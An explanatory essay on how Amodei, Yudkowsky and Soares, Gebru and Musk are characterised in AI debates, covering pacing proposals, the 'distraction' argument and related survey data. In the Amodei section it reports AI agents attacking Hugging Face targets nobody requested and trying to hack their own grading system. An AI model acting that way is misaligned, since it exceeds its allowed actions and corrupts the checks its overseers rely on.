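Whether his messages are equally balanced depends on what one counts. He has written one very long essay on benefits and one on risks, which supports him. But in the essay on benefits he wrote that he and Anthropic hadn't talked that much about the upsides and would probably continue to "talk a lot about risks". He may have changed his habits since. Even a perfect balance would not answer Baker, who complained about the effect on the public, because an audience that hears as much about curing disease as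 about human extinction may still talk mostly about extinction afterward.

Amodei could also be right about distrust but wrong about the warnings. People who distrust tech companies will discount a company's promise of cures because it has something to sell. But when the head of that company says its product could be dangerous, he appears to be speaking against his own interest, so they may well believe him. Distrust would then make his warnings more persuasive. Polls can show whether opinion moved with the warnings, but neither man seems to have offered much evidence about cause in this exchange.

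### Asking for a slower pace

Four weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, even though his warnings were supposed to prevent such a slowdown. He again opened with the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and he mentioned his father and an early-stage cancer that he survived, which would have been untreatable fifty years ago.

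Amodei says two developments changed his mind. The first was that AI had begun to do much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July, when the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. He concedes that the damage was minimal, but worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

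Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like an employee's, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

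None of this would halt the training of new models, and Amodei says progress would still seem fast. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is close to Huang's argument that engineers learn safety by building. Amodei thinks they have now built systems worth studying, and that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wants the time for public debate. In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

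Amodei has changed his position. He used to get angry when someone said "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down", and he now does want to slow things down. But he had left room for this in January, when he wrote that much stronger action might eventually be justified, depending on better evidence of imminent and concrete danger. One can doubt that the Hugging Face attack was such evidence, but it is harder to argue that he had wanted a slowdown all along and was waiting for an excuse. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa has the opposite suspicion. After Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause development earlier in 2026, he told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

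Slowing down is compatible with hope if the delay costs less than it saves. Under the earlier assumption that AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, two years of delay would cost 12 million lives. That is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

12 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.15 percentage points.

Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%. At 10%, a two-year delay for safety work would be justified if it removed just 1.5% of that risk, and he expects it to remove much more. Even so, a patient who died in the second year of the delay would be in the same position as Amodei's father, who died a few years before a much better treatment for his illness arrived.

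Amodei's later proposals might cause a delay of far less than two years. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, he suggests a law that would bar companies, for perhaps 60–90 days, from using a significantly better model to improve future models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates the effect in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In his model, which he describes as very uncertain, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary version, a 14-day wait, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. If cures were delayed by five months, the threshold above would fall to about 0.03 percentage points.

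Lifland thinks this is much too little. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. Amodei is plainly more optimistic than Lifland. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and believes the right choices can make the risks "very small".

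Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter want AI to advance at least as quickly as their opponents do. The opponents expect progress that is rapid by historical standards, while the signatories expect AI that builds AI to go enormously faster than that unless someone intervenes. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that takes a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. The argument works only if AI can speed up its own development that much. If it can't, pacing would either change nothing or slow down ordinary progress.

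### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much darker prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They write in *Are you just pessimistic?*, on the book's website, that they are much more enthusiastic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, biotechnology, nanotechnology and new drugs, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They think the future will probably be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

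Those who warn about AI make an exception for superintelligence because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build more powerful technologies. They argue that researchers are trying to build machines far smarter than people and will probably succeed, that current methods give researchers very little control over what such machines aim for, and that most possible aims are bad for humanity.

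Some technologists who warn about AI explain why hopeful stories don't reassure them by imagining a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is aiming for it. They think a good future with superintelligence is similarly specific.

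Amodei disagrees with this kind of argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He doesn't think machines will inevitably seek power, or even that reasoning from first principles can show they probably will. He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the vast amounts of human writing they learn from, whereas the pessimists tacitly assume a machine that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. If he is right, developers start much closer to a good outcome than this argument suggests. A commenter in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that the single-minded machine is "a carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. Amodei also thinks humanlike motives could go badly wrong. For example, a model might imitate the rebellious machines in the science fiction it learned from, or develop a paranoid personality.

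Yudkowsky and Soares are optimists about most technology, but about AI only indirectly. They believe that humanity can still stop, and that with a lot more time it could learn to build superintelligence safely. Their overall estimate of doom therefore depends heavily on politics. Suppose they put the chance of death at 95% if someone builds superintelligence soon, and at zero if nobody does (both figures are invented). If they thought the world had a 50% chance of stopping, their overall estimate would be 47.5%. With a 90% chance of stopping, it would be 9.5%, slightly below the bottom of Amodei's range.

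Someone could therefore expect almost certain death from a technology and still be fairly hopeful about the future, because they hope nobody will build it. It would be very odd to call that optimism about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe themselves as "realists", neither optimists nor pessimists by disposition. Some writers already use that name for Melanie Mitchell and Timnit Gebru's camp, so it does little to identify either group.

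### Job losses and delay

Amodei's forecast about jobs is harder to fit into an optimistic account than his forecast about catastrophe. He can say that careful work removes the danger of catastrophe and keeps the benefits of the technology. But a system that does office work very well will replace office workers when it works as its makers intended.

If AI ended a trainee accountant's career and gave a sixty-year-old patient another fifteen years to live, the patient would have every reason to welcome that future, but the trainee would have reason to only if some of the wealth reached her or she found other work. Amodei doesn't assume either, since he counts mass unemployment and concentrated wealth among the risks. Huang is more optimistic about jobs because he expects AI to create demand for workers, as he says it did in radiology. Amodei can still be optimistic about AI's overall effect,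 though that is little comfort to the people who lose out.

Amodei's wish for a slower pace is easier to reconcile with optimism. Someone who expected nothing good from AI would have no reason to prefer a delay of a year or two to a permanent ban. Amodei also meets the plain definition of an optimist applied to Ruth, since by his own estimates survival is at least three times as likely as destruction.

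Amodei's optimism about technology is an answer to the people who call him a Luddite, but not to those who say he exaggerates the danger, because someone who loves technology can still misjudge how dangerous it is. His optimism also depends on companies and governments acting carefully, but Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated after the September essay, according to NDTV. If governments refuse to act, Amodei will have to rely on voluntary restraint by companies or become less optimistic.

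## The case that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics of the AI industry reject both Andreessen's and Amodei's pictures of AI. They say that promises of abundance and predictions of extinction both exaggerate what AI can do and draw attention away from people it already harms, such as workers whose pay it cuts and artists whose work companies took without asking.

Timnit Gebru is probably the best known of these critics. She co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to TIME, she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is independent of the large companies.

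### The premise that hype and alarm share

In an interview that the AI Now Institute published before an international AI summit in February 2026, Gebru said that companies want to build a "digital machine god", one giant model for every task. She said that in trying, they end up "stealing data, killing the environment, exploiting labor". Her main example is Whisper, OpenAI's system for transcribing speech, which doctors use for patient notes. Whisper invents whole passages, whereas older systems only misheard words. In one case it turned a remark about a man wearing a necklace into one about a man with a "terror knife" who killed people.

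That harm comes from a system that works badly, so it fits poorly into both the optimists' account of AI and the account of those who warn about it. Gebru also thinks that exaggeration is itself harmful. When Meta announced a single model that could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small African language companies to close because Facebook had "solved it".

Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, and the linguist Emily Bender made the same argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American in early 2024. They called the threat of extinction a "fantasy of all-powerful machines possibly going rogue" and listed dangers they considered real, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages.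 They compared chatbots to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toys that answer any question with a stock phrase.

Luccioni and LaCroix made the argument again in November 2026 in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, a paper about protests against AI. They say that the utopian and dystopian visions both assume the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI becomes more capable as companies make models bigger. Belief in this hypothesis has led companies to build huge data centres, which strain local electricity and water supplies.

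Luccioni and LaCroix also criticise the term "AI", which covers a small program that looks for tumours, a chatbot and an imaginary superintelligence. Companies benefit from this vagueness. An executive can defend the electricity that chatbots use by saying that AI will help with climate change, although the programs that help most are usually of a different kind and far smaller. Protesters also blur these things together, on placards that show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on water use. Luccioni and LaCroix think that people who attack "AI" as one autonomous thing end up confirming the industry's account of its power.

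The critics are right that the hopes and the fears depend on a common forecast, as they do in Amodei's two essays. But that forecast is broader than the scaling hypothesis. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* years before anyone built a large chatbot, so people can fear very capable AI without believing that making models bigger is the way to build it. A premise shared by two opposing camps may also be true, as when car makers and road safety campaigners both assume that cars go fast.

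The premise also looks stronger now than it did in early 2024, because AI agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that calling the agents autonomous made OpenAI's security failures look like quirks of the machine, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety should have applied. They have a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't make the agents less dangerous. The law holds dog owners responsible partly because dogs do things their owners never asked for, and the same reasoning could apply to companies and their agents.

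### Three claims about distraction

Even before ChatGPT, some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might distract people from the pressing issues of the day. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Optimists have made this charge too. Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, has called the idea that human-level AI is imminent "a distraction", according to Obsolete.

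People who make this charge may mean any of three things:

- **The public:** people who hear about extinction worry less about bias, surveillance or lost jobs.
- **Policymakers:** governments spend their limited time on imaginary future systems and neglect the ones in use.
- **Authority:** if AI is a mysterious danger that only its makers understand, the makers get to decide what happens to it.

Evidence about the public doesn't settle the other two, because a government could hold a summit about extinction while its voters kept worrying about their jobs.

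*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers each step of the distraction argument separately. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. They would need to show that the talk caused the investment, and that the investment then took attention from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build AI then made people afraid.

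Even if talk of extinction were proven to draw attention away from present harms, that would not show that anyone had made a mistake. If the chance of extinction is 10%, governments should probably move some effort towards preventing it, even if other problems then get less. If the chance is practically zero, any such effort is wasted. The distraction argument therefore depends on the earlier claim that AI is much weaker than both camps believe, and it can't be used to prove that claim.

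### The test on the public

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first claim directly in three online survey experiments in 2024, which they report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

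In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the style would not vary between groups.

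Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance that it would happen within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it did. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the P-value after correcting for multiple tests, which researchers usually want to be below 0.05.

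| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
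| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read headlines about extinction rated AI's capability to cause it about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale, so the headlines did affect them. If the headlines had distracted them from immediate harms, the other seven changes should be negative, but six are positive. Only one of the six is statistically solid, so the results don't establish that extinction stories make people more worried about bias.

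The exception is the drop of 0.42 in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one of each kind. But half the participants in the second experiment were British and none in the third were, so nobody has fully repeated the test that produced the drop.

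Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely, though they expected the two kinds to have about equal impact. These ratings are weak evidence of people's priorities. Biased decisions and deepfakes already exist, so even someone who campaigns full-time against extinction could give the same answers.

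A more important limitation is that participants saw five headlines once and answered questions in the same survey, whereas newspaper readers have seen such stories for years. Repetition might produce a distraction that one sitting can't, or the effects might fade within days. Participants could also give both extinction and job losses a nine, but people's attention is more limited. Someone who spends the evening watching a film about superintelligence doesn't spend it reading about faulty welfare software. The first two experiments did ask people to rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but the article tests the distraction claim on the ratings.

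Hoes states the result more carefully than the article's title does, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The result still seriously weakens the claim that such discussion distracts the public, which critics had mostly asserted without testing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, said after the article came out that he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, and he no longer believed the claim about policy either.

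### Lawmakers, editors and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result comes from a survey of attitudes, which can't show what a parliament debates or a foundation funds. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

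Talk of extinction has reached governments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives two examples. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an international summit on existential risks from AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, aimed largely at such risks, though the governor vetoed it. The House of Lords, however, has said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

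The best count comes from *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which compared all 18 reports published by American state AI committees with academic papers on AI risk. Discrimination appeared in 61% of the reports, and greater inequality or worse jobs in 44%. The risk of AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, which is the core of the loss-of-control worry, appeared in 48% of the academic papers but in none of the reports.

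Some present harms still got little attention. Only 16% of the reports mentioned environmental damage, and 16% mentioned the concentration of power. Talk of extinction can't have displaced these subjects in reports that didn't discuss runaway AI. But the committees wrote about benefits in more depth than risks in every sector, and they mentioned no risks for agriculture.

Hopes for AI also seem to have done more than fears about it to draw Congress's attention away from present harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. She found that senators and witnesses kept returning to three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must lead. She thinks these ideas made existing harms seem worth accepting. One of the largest promises came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist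 who had warned about AI and signed the pause letter. He told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

Leach did not count how often anyone mentioned extinction, so her study can't rule out that the subject took up time. But two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but still said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

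*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) found a similar enthusiasm in 33 national parliaments. It searched about 1.5 million speeches from 2023 to 2026 for what politicians said about AI and work. Of the policy responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about supporting or investing in AI, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, and only 2.3% were about compensating workers who lose out. The study didn't measure talk of extinction, so it can't test the distraction claim, but it suggests that excitement about AI can lead a parliament to neglect displaced workers.

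The evidence about editors comes from what they publish. In North American coverage of AI risks, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found existential risks in 6.7% and societal risks in 50.9%.

There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction diverts funding from present harms. The Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk, but nobody knows whether any of it would otherwise have gone to research on bias or labour. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years in 2021, then $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. One funder's grants don't show what happened across the field, and groups working on present harms might have raised more if extinction had stayed out of the news.

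### Who gets to decide

Luccioni and LaCroix's claim about authority starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics. In a typical panic, politicians and newspapers condemn a group of outsiders, such as a youth subculture. With AI, many of the loudest warnings come from the people who build it, and who may gain from giving them. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this turns political questions into technical ones. Residents of a town might want to vote on whether a data centre may use their water. But if the main question is how to control a superintelligence, they seem to have nothing useful to contribute, and engineers make the decisions.

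Industry insiders do have a lot of influence. Leach found that they were the dominant group of witnesses at the Senate hearings. According to Migineishvili and colleagues, 19 of the 35 outsiders who informed New Jersey's AI committee came from industry, even though the committee's report called for more public involvement.

New Jersey's report is also one of the 18 that never mention AI pursuing its own goals. So companies can fill a committee's list of advisers even when nobody raises that danger, perhaps because they know the technology and can afford to send people to meetings. Warnings can also bring in people from outside the companies. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, both university scientists who had signed the pause letter, testified beside Amodei at one of the Senate hearings. Amodei's plan for outside evaluators would also move some authority from the companies to other experts, though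 not to the town.

Timnit Gebru wants AI research to be funded by sources other than corporations or the military. She told Scientific American in July 2026 that the research had become "corporate-driven and sloppy." DAIR is building its own small computing cluster for about $400,000, and she estimates that renting the same capacity from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year. Researchers who didn't depend on the industry could check its claims about both cures and catastrophe.

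## How Elon Musk has been described since 2014

Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, and for most of that time he has also funded or run companies that develop it. Reporters and rivals have called him an AI sceptic, an alarmist, an optimist and a salesman. His record is a good test of these descriptions because he has spoken about AI so often and his business interests have changed so much.

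### The "demon" remark and the founding of OpenAI

In October 2014, an audience member at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Musk about AI. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he guessed it was "probably" humanity's biggest existential threat. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be national or international oversight, so that people would not "do something very foolish". He added that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is wrongly sure he can control the demon.

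Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon was about overconfidence, and he wanted oversight of the people developing it. The press focused on the demon instead. The headline of HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* makes a joke of it, and the article explains that Musk meant "Skynet-level AI", after the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Almost twelve years later, *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presented the line as a quote of the day on the website TechRadar.

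Others tried to reconcile the warning with what they knew of Musk. Edelstein wrote in *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* that many people expected Musk to lead them to a technological utopia, but that he wanted "nothing to do with" AI. The same article mentions his investments in AI companies. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the actor Ashton Kutcher had put $40 million into Vicarious, which planned to build an artificial brain that could think like a person. Musk had told CNBC in June that he liked to "keep an eye" on AI, and he was already citing *Terminator*, according to The Register (2014). He had also joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, according to CSER's *elon musk warns of existential risk from ai*.

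In 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, then a non-profit, with Sam Altman and others. Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire*, writes that they hoped to address the existential risks of AI. The next year Musk told an interviewer that "not all AI futures are benign" and that any digital superintelligence needed to be benign. He feared that either the AI or "the people controlling the computer" might rule as despots. ITIF had just counted him among the winners of its Luddite Award, even though he was by then helping to build the technology. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, an essay for Fortune, refers readers who want to know more about his fears to OpenAI, a laboratory trying to create safe artificial general intelligence.

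### The quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg

In July 2017 Musk called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked governments to regulate it soon. When a viewer asked Zuckerberg about this during a live broadcast, he said he was "really optimistic" about AI and did not understand "naysayers" who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*). Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

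Zuckerberg also said that developers should take care over what they make and how people will use it. Musk had asked for much the same care in 2014, and both men had invested in Vicarious. They disagreed about how bad things could get and whether governments should act, but Zuckerberg presented the disagreement as one between hopeful and negative people. Lui's article calls Musk one of the technology industry's "most vocal AI sceptics", which is also confusing, because a sceptic about a technology usually doubts that it will work, and Musk was afraid that AI would work extremely well.

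### The pause letter, xAI and the chance of annihilation

Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Isn’t an Optimist, He’s a Salesman* accuses him of wanting the pause to slow OpenAI and other competitors while he hired staff.

The letter called for a pause on only the most advanced AI systems, not on all AI research, as the article says. This correction strengthens the accusation against Musk, because a new company has no advanced system to pause. xAI could have spent the six months recruiting and buying chips while the leading companies waited, so Musk stood to gain. Still, people without an AI company signed the same letter, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Musk had asked for oversight before OpenAI existed. He may have believed in the pause while also knowing that it would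 benefit him.

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 for abandoning the company's non-profit aim. At the trial in 2026, he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI could "kill us all", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. Describing the stakes in frightening terms helped his case because he was arguing about what OpenAI had been founded to do, but he had been citing *The Terminator* since 2014. He lost the case in May.

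Attack of the Fanboy also reports that Musk puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 10–20%. The New York Times gave the same figures for the chance of AI "going bad", which is vaguer. Even if he meant the first, he thinks humanity is four to nine times as likely to survive as to die out. The figures do not show how good he expects life to be if humanity survives.

### Davos, January 2026

Musk described that life in January 2026, when Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, interviewed him at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. By then Musk's companies were developing chatbots, self-driving cars and a humanoid robot called Optimus.

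In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, Musk says that AI and robotics are "the path to abundance for all" and the only way to give everyone a very high standard of living. A few sentences later he says "we need to be very careful with AI" and that nobody wants to end up in *Terminator*. He expects that "in the benign scenario" robots will outnumber people and produce so much that nobody will be able to think of anything else to ask for. He is "very optimistic" overall, and recommends robots for looking after children, "assuming it's very safe".

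At the end, Musk told the audience that for quality of life it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. This may be good advice about mood, since a cheerful person probably enjoys life more than a worried person facing the same future. It would be terrible advice for deciding how thoroughly to test an AI system, because being wrongly optimistic about a "Terminator outcome" would mean everyone dies. Musk presumably did not intend it that way, since he had asked for care a few minutes earlier.

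Gizmodo called the closing line the most disingenuous of the interview. The article sets it beside Musk's other recent statements, including that Western civilisation "is doomed" unless people act against "suicidal empathy", and argues that optimism helps him sell things and excuses his late deliveries. Rogelberg's article also treats the appearance as a pitch for Musk's companies. It notes that two days before he promised billions of robots, Musk had said Optimus production would be "agonizingly slow" at first.

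Some reports also made his forecasts sound firmer than they were. Musk said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. NDTV (2026) reported this as a claim that AI was already smarter than any individual human.

### "Dario is right"

In February 2026 xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX, which later paid $60 billion for Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. In August Musk told Cursor's staff that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. Landymore (2026), citing a report in The Information, calls this reasoning self-serving in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, and asks why it matters who builds the technology first if nobody can control it.

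Three weeks later, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and Musk shared it on X with the words "Dario is right". He also reposted his August 2014 warning that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, adding "12 years ago", according to Minval Politika's *Маск забил тревогу из-за ИИ*. ABC Color's *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) points out that, unlike Amodei and Altman, Musk did not expressly promise to let independent evaluators into his company.

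Two days after Musk said he agreed with Amodei, he explained at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles that he had meant Amodei's judgement of the danger and not any particular plan for regulation, according to 李 in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Many readers will have concluded that he wanted to slow down. Khaleej Times reported in the headline of *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026) that he agreed "on slowing AI development". That was a fair guess on the day, since slowing down was the point of the essay.

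At the summit, Musk proposed that competitors test each other's models before release. He wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four Chinese ones to take part, according to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026). He thinks a company has a conflict of interest when it tests its own models, and that a model can learn to pass one company's tests without becoming safer. Rivals would use different tests and have a strong incentive to report what they found. Companies could start immediately, without a new regulator, though more regulation might follow. They could also keep logs to catch a tester who tried to copy the model.

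The proposal would expose Musk's models to his competitors and theirs to him, so it isn't merely a way to hold competitors back. But it is about testing, and companies that passed could keep going as fast as they liked.

Musk also accused his rivals of contradicting themselves. He thought people should believe OpenAI and Anthropic when they called their models dangerous, but found it absurd for a company to cite a 10% chance of killing humanity and then ask investors how many shares they wanted, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). The accusation also applies to him. His own estimate of that risk is 10–20%, and SpaceX's four largest deals to supply AI computing power were worth roughly $45.7 billion a year, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He's Been 'Sounding the Alarm' on AI*.

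In the commentary *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) says that Musk lost nothing by using the three words and that he did not defend the position after Donald Trump rejected it. At the summit Musk repeated that the danger was serious, but he had backed away from the plan that Trump objected to. He spent about $250 million supporting Trump's party in the midterm elections, according to Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026). When the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Musk answered "It's a Brave New World". Roy (2026), in *It's a Brave New World*, interprets this as criticism of her proposal. That is plausible, but "Brave New World" is also the title of a novel about a technological dystopia, and Musk did not explain what he meant.

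### What the headlines left out

Musk often mentions a danger together with a remedy or a hope, but headlines often include only one of them. Asked at the All-In Summit whether everyone would be dead within ten years, he said he did not want to disappoint anyone, but we will all die one day anyway. Cumhuriyet (2026) reports that he then warned that AI might seize control of military systems and proposed tests by competitors. *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması* (Topçu, 2026) has only the joke in its headline.

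In December 2026 Musk said that a natural disaster, a nuclear world war or AI could endanger civilisation. The headline of Ведомости's *Маск* (2026) mentions only that there is always a risk of humanity's destruction. The page title of РИА Новости's *Человечество может оказаться под угрозой из-за развития ИИ, заявил Маск* (2026) mentions only AI, but the headline above the article also includes the natural disaster.

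The table below also includes *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026), an article on the World Economic Forum's website that summarises the interview with Fink.

| Source | Headline or page title | What Musk also said |
|---|---|---|
| Live Science, October 2014 | "Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'" | This was a guess, and there should perhaps be "some regulatory oversight" |
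| Akram, January 2026 | "why technology could shape a more 'abundant future'" | "We need to be very careful with AI", to avoid *Terminator* |
| Topçu, September 2026 | "One day we will all die" (translated) | Competitors should test each other's models |
| РИА Новости, December 2026 | "Humanity could be under threat from the development of AI" (translated) | So could a natural disaster or a nuclear war |

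Three of the four headlines make Musk sound gloomier than he was, and Akram's makes him sound more cheerful, though Akram's article does mention *Terminator* in half a sentence. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often editors shift the tone in each direction, but they do show how someone who reads only headlines could get two quite different impressions of him.

### Four readings of the record

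People who call Musk a pessimist can cite his "demon" remark, his comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons, his testimony and the odds he has given. But that description alone leaves out what he said at Davos and nearly everything he has done with his money. It also leaves out his requests for oversight in 2014, regulation in 2017, a pause in 2023 and tests by competitors in 2026. He would have had little reason to make any of these requests if he thought disaster was certain.

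It is more accurate to call Musk an optimist about technology in general. That description fits his work on rockets, electric cars and robots. In 2014 it could also fit his warnings about AI, if AI was his one exception, as superintelligence is for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Musk no longer makes that exception, since he told Fink that AI and robotics are the only route to abundance. The description also leaves out the concern about disaster in his enthusiasm for space. He said at Davos that consciousness is like "a tiny candle in a vast darkness" and that people should settle other planets in case of a disaster on Earth, though taking that precaution doesn't necessarily make him gloomy.

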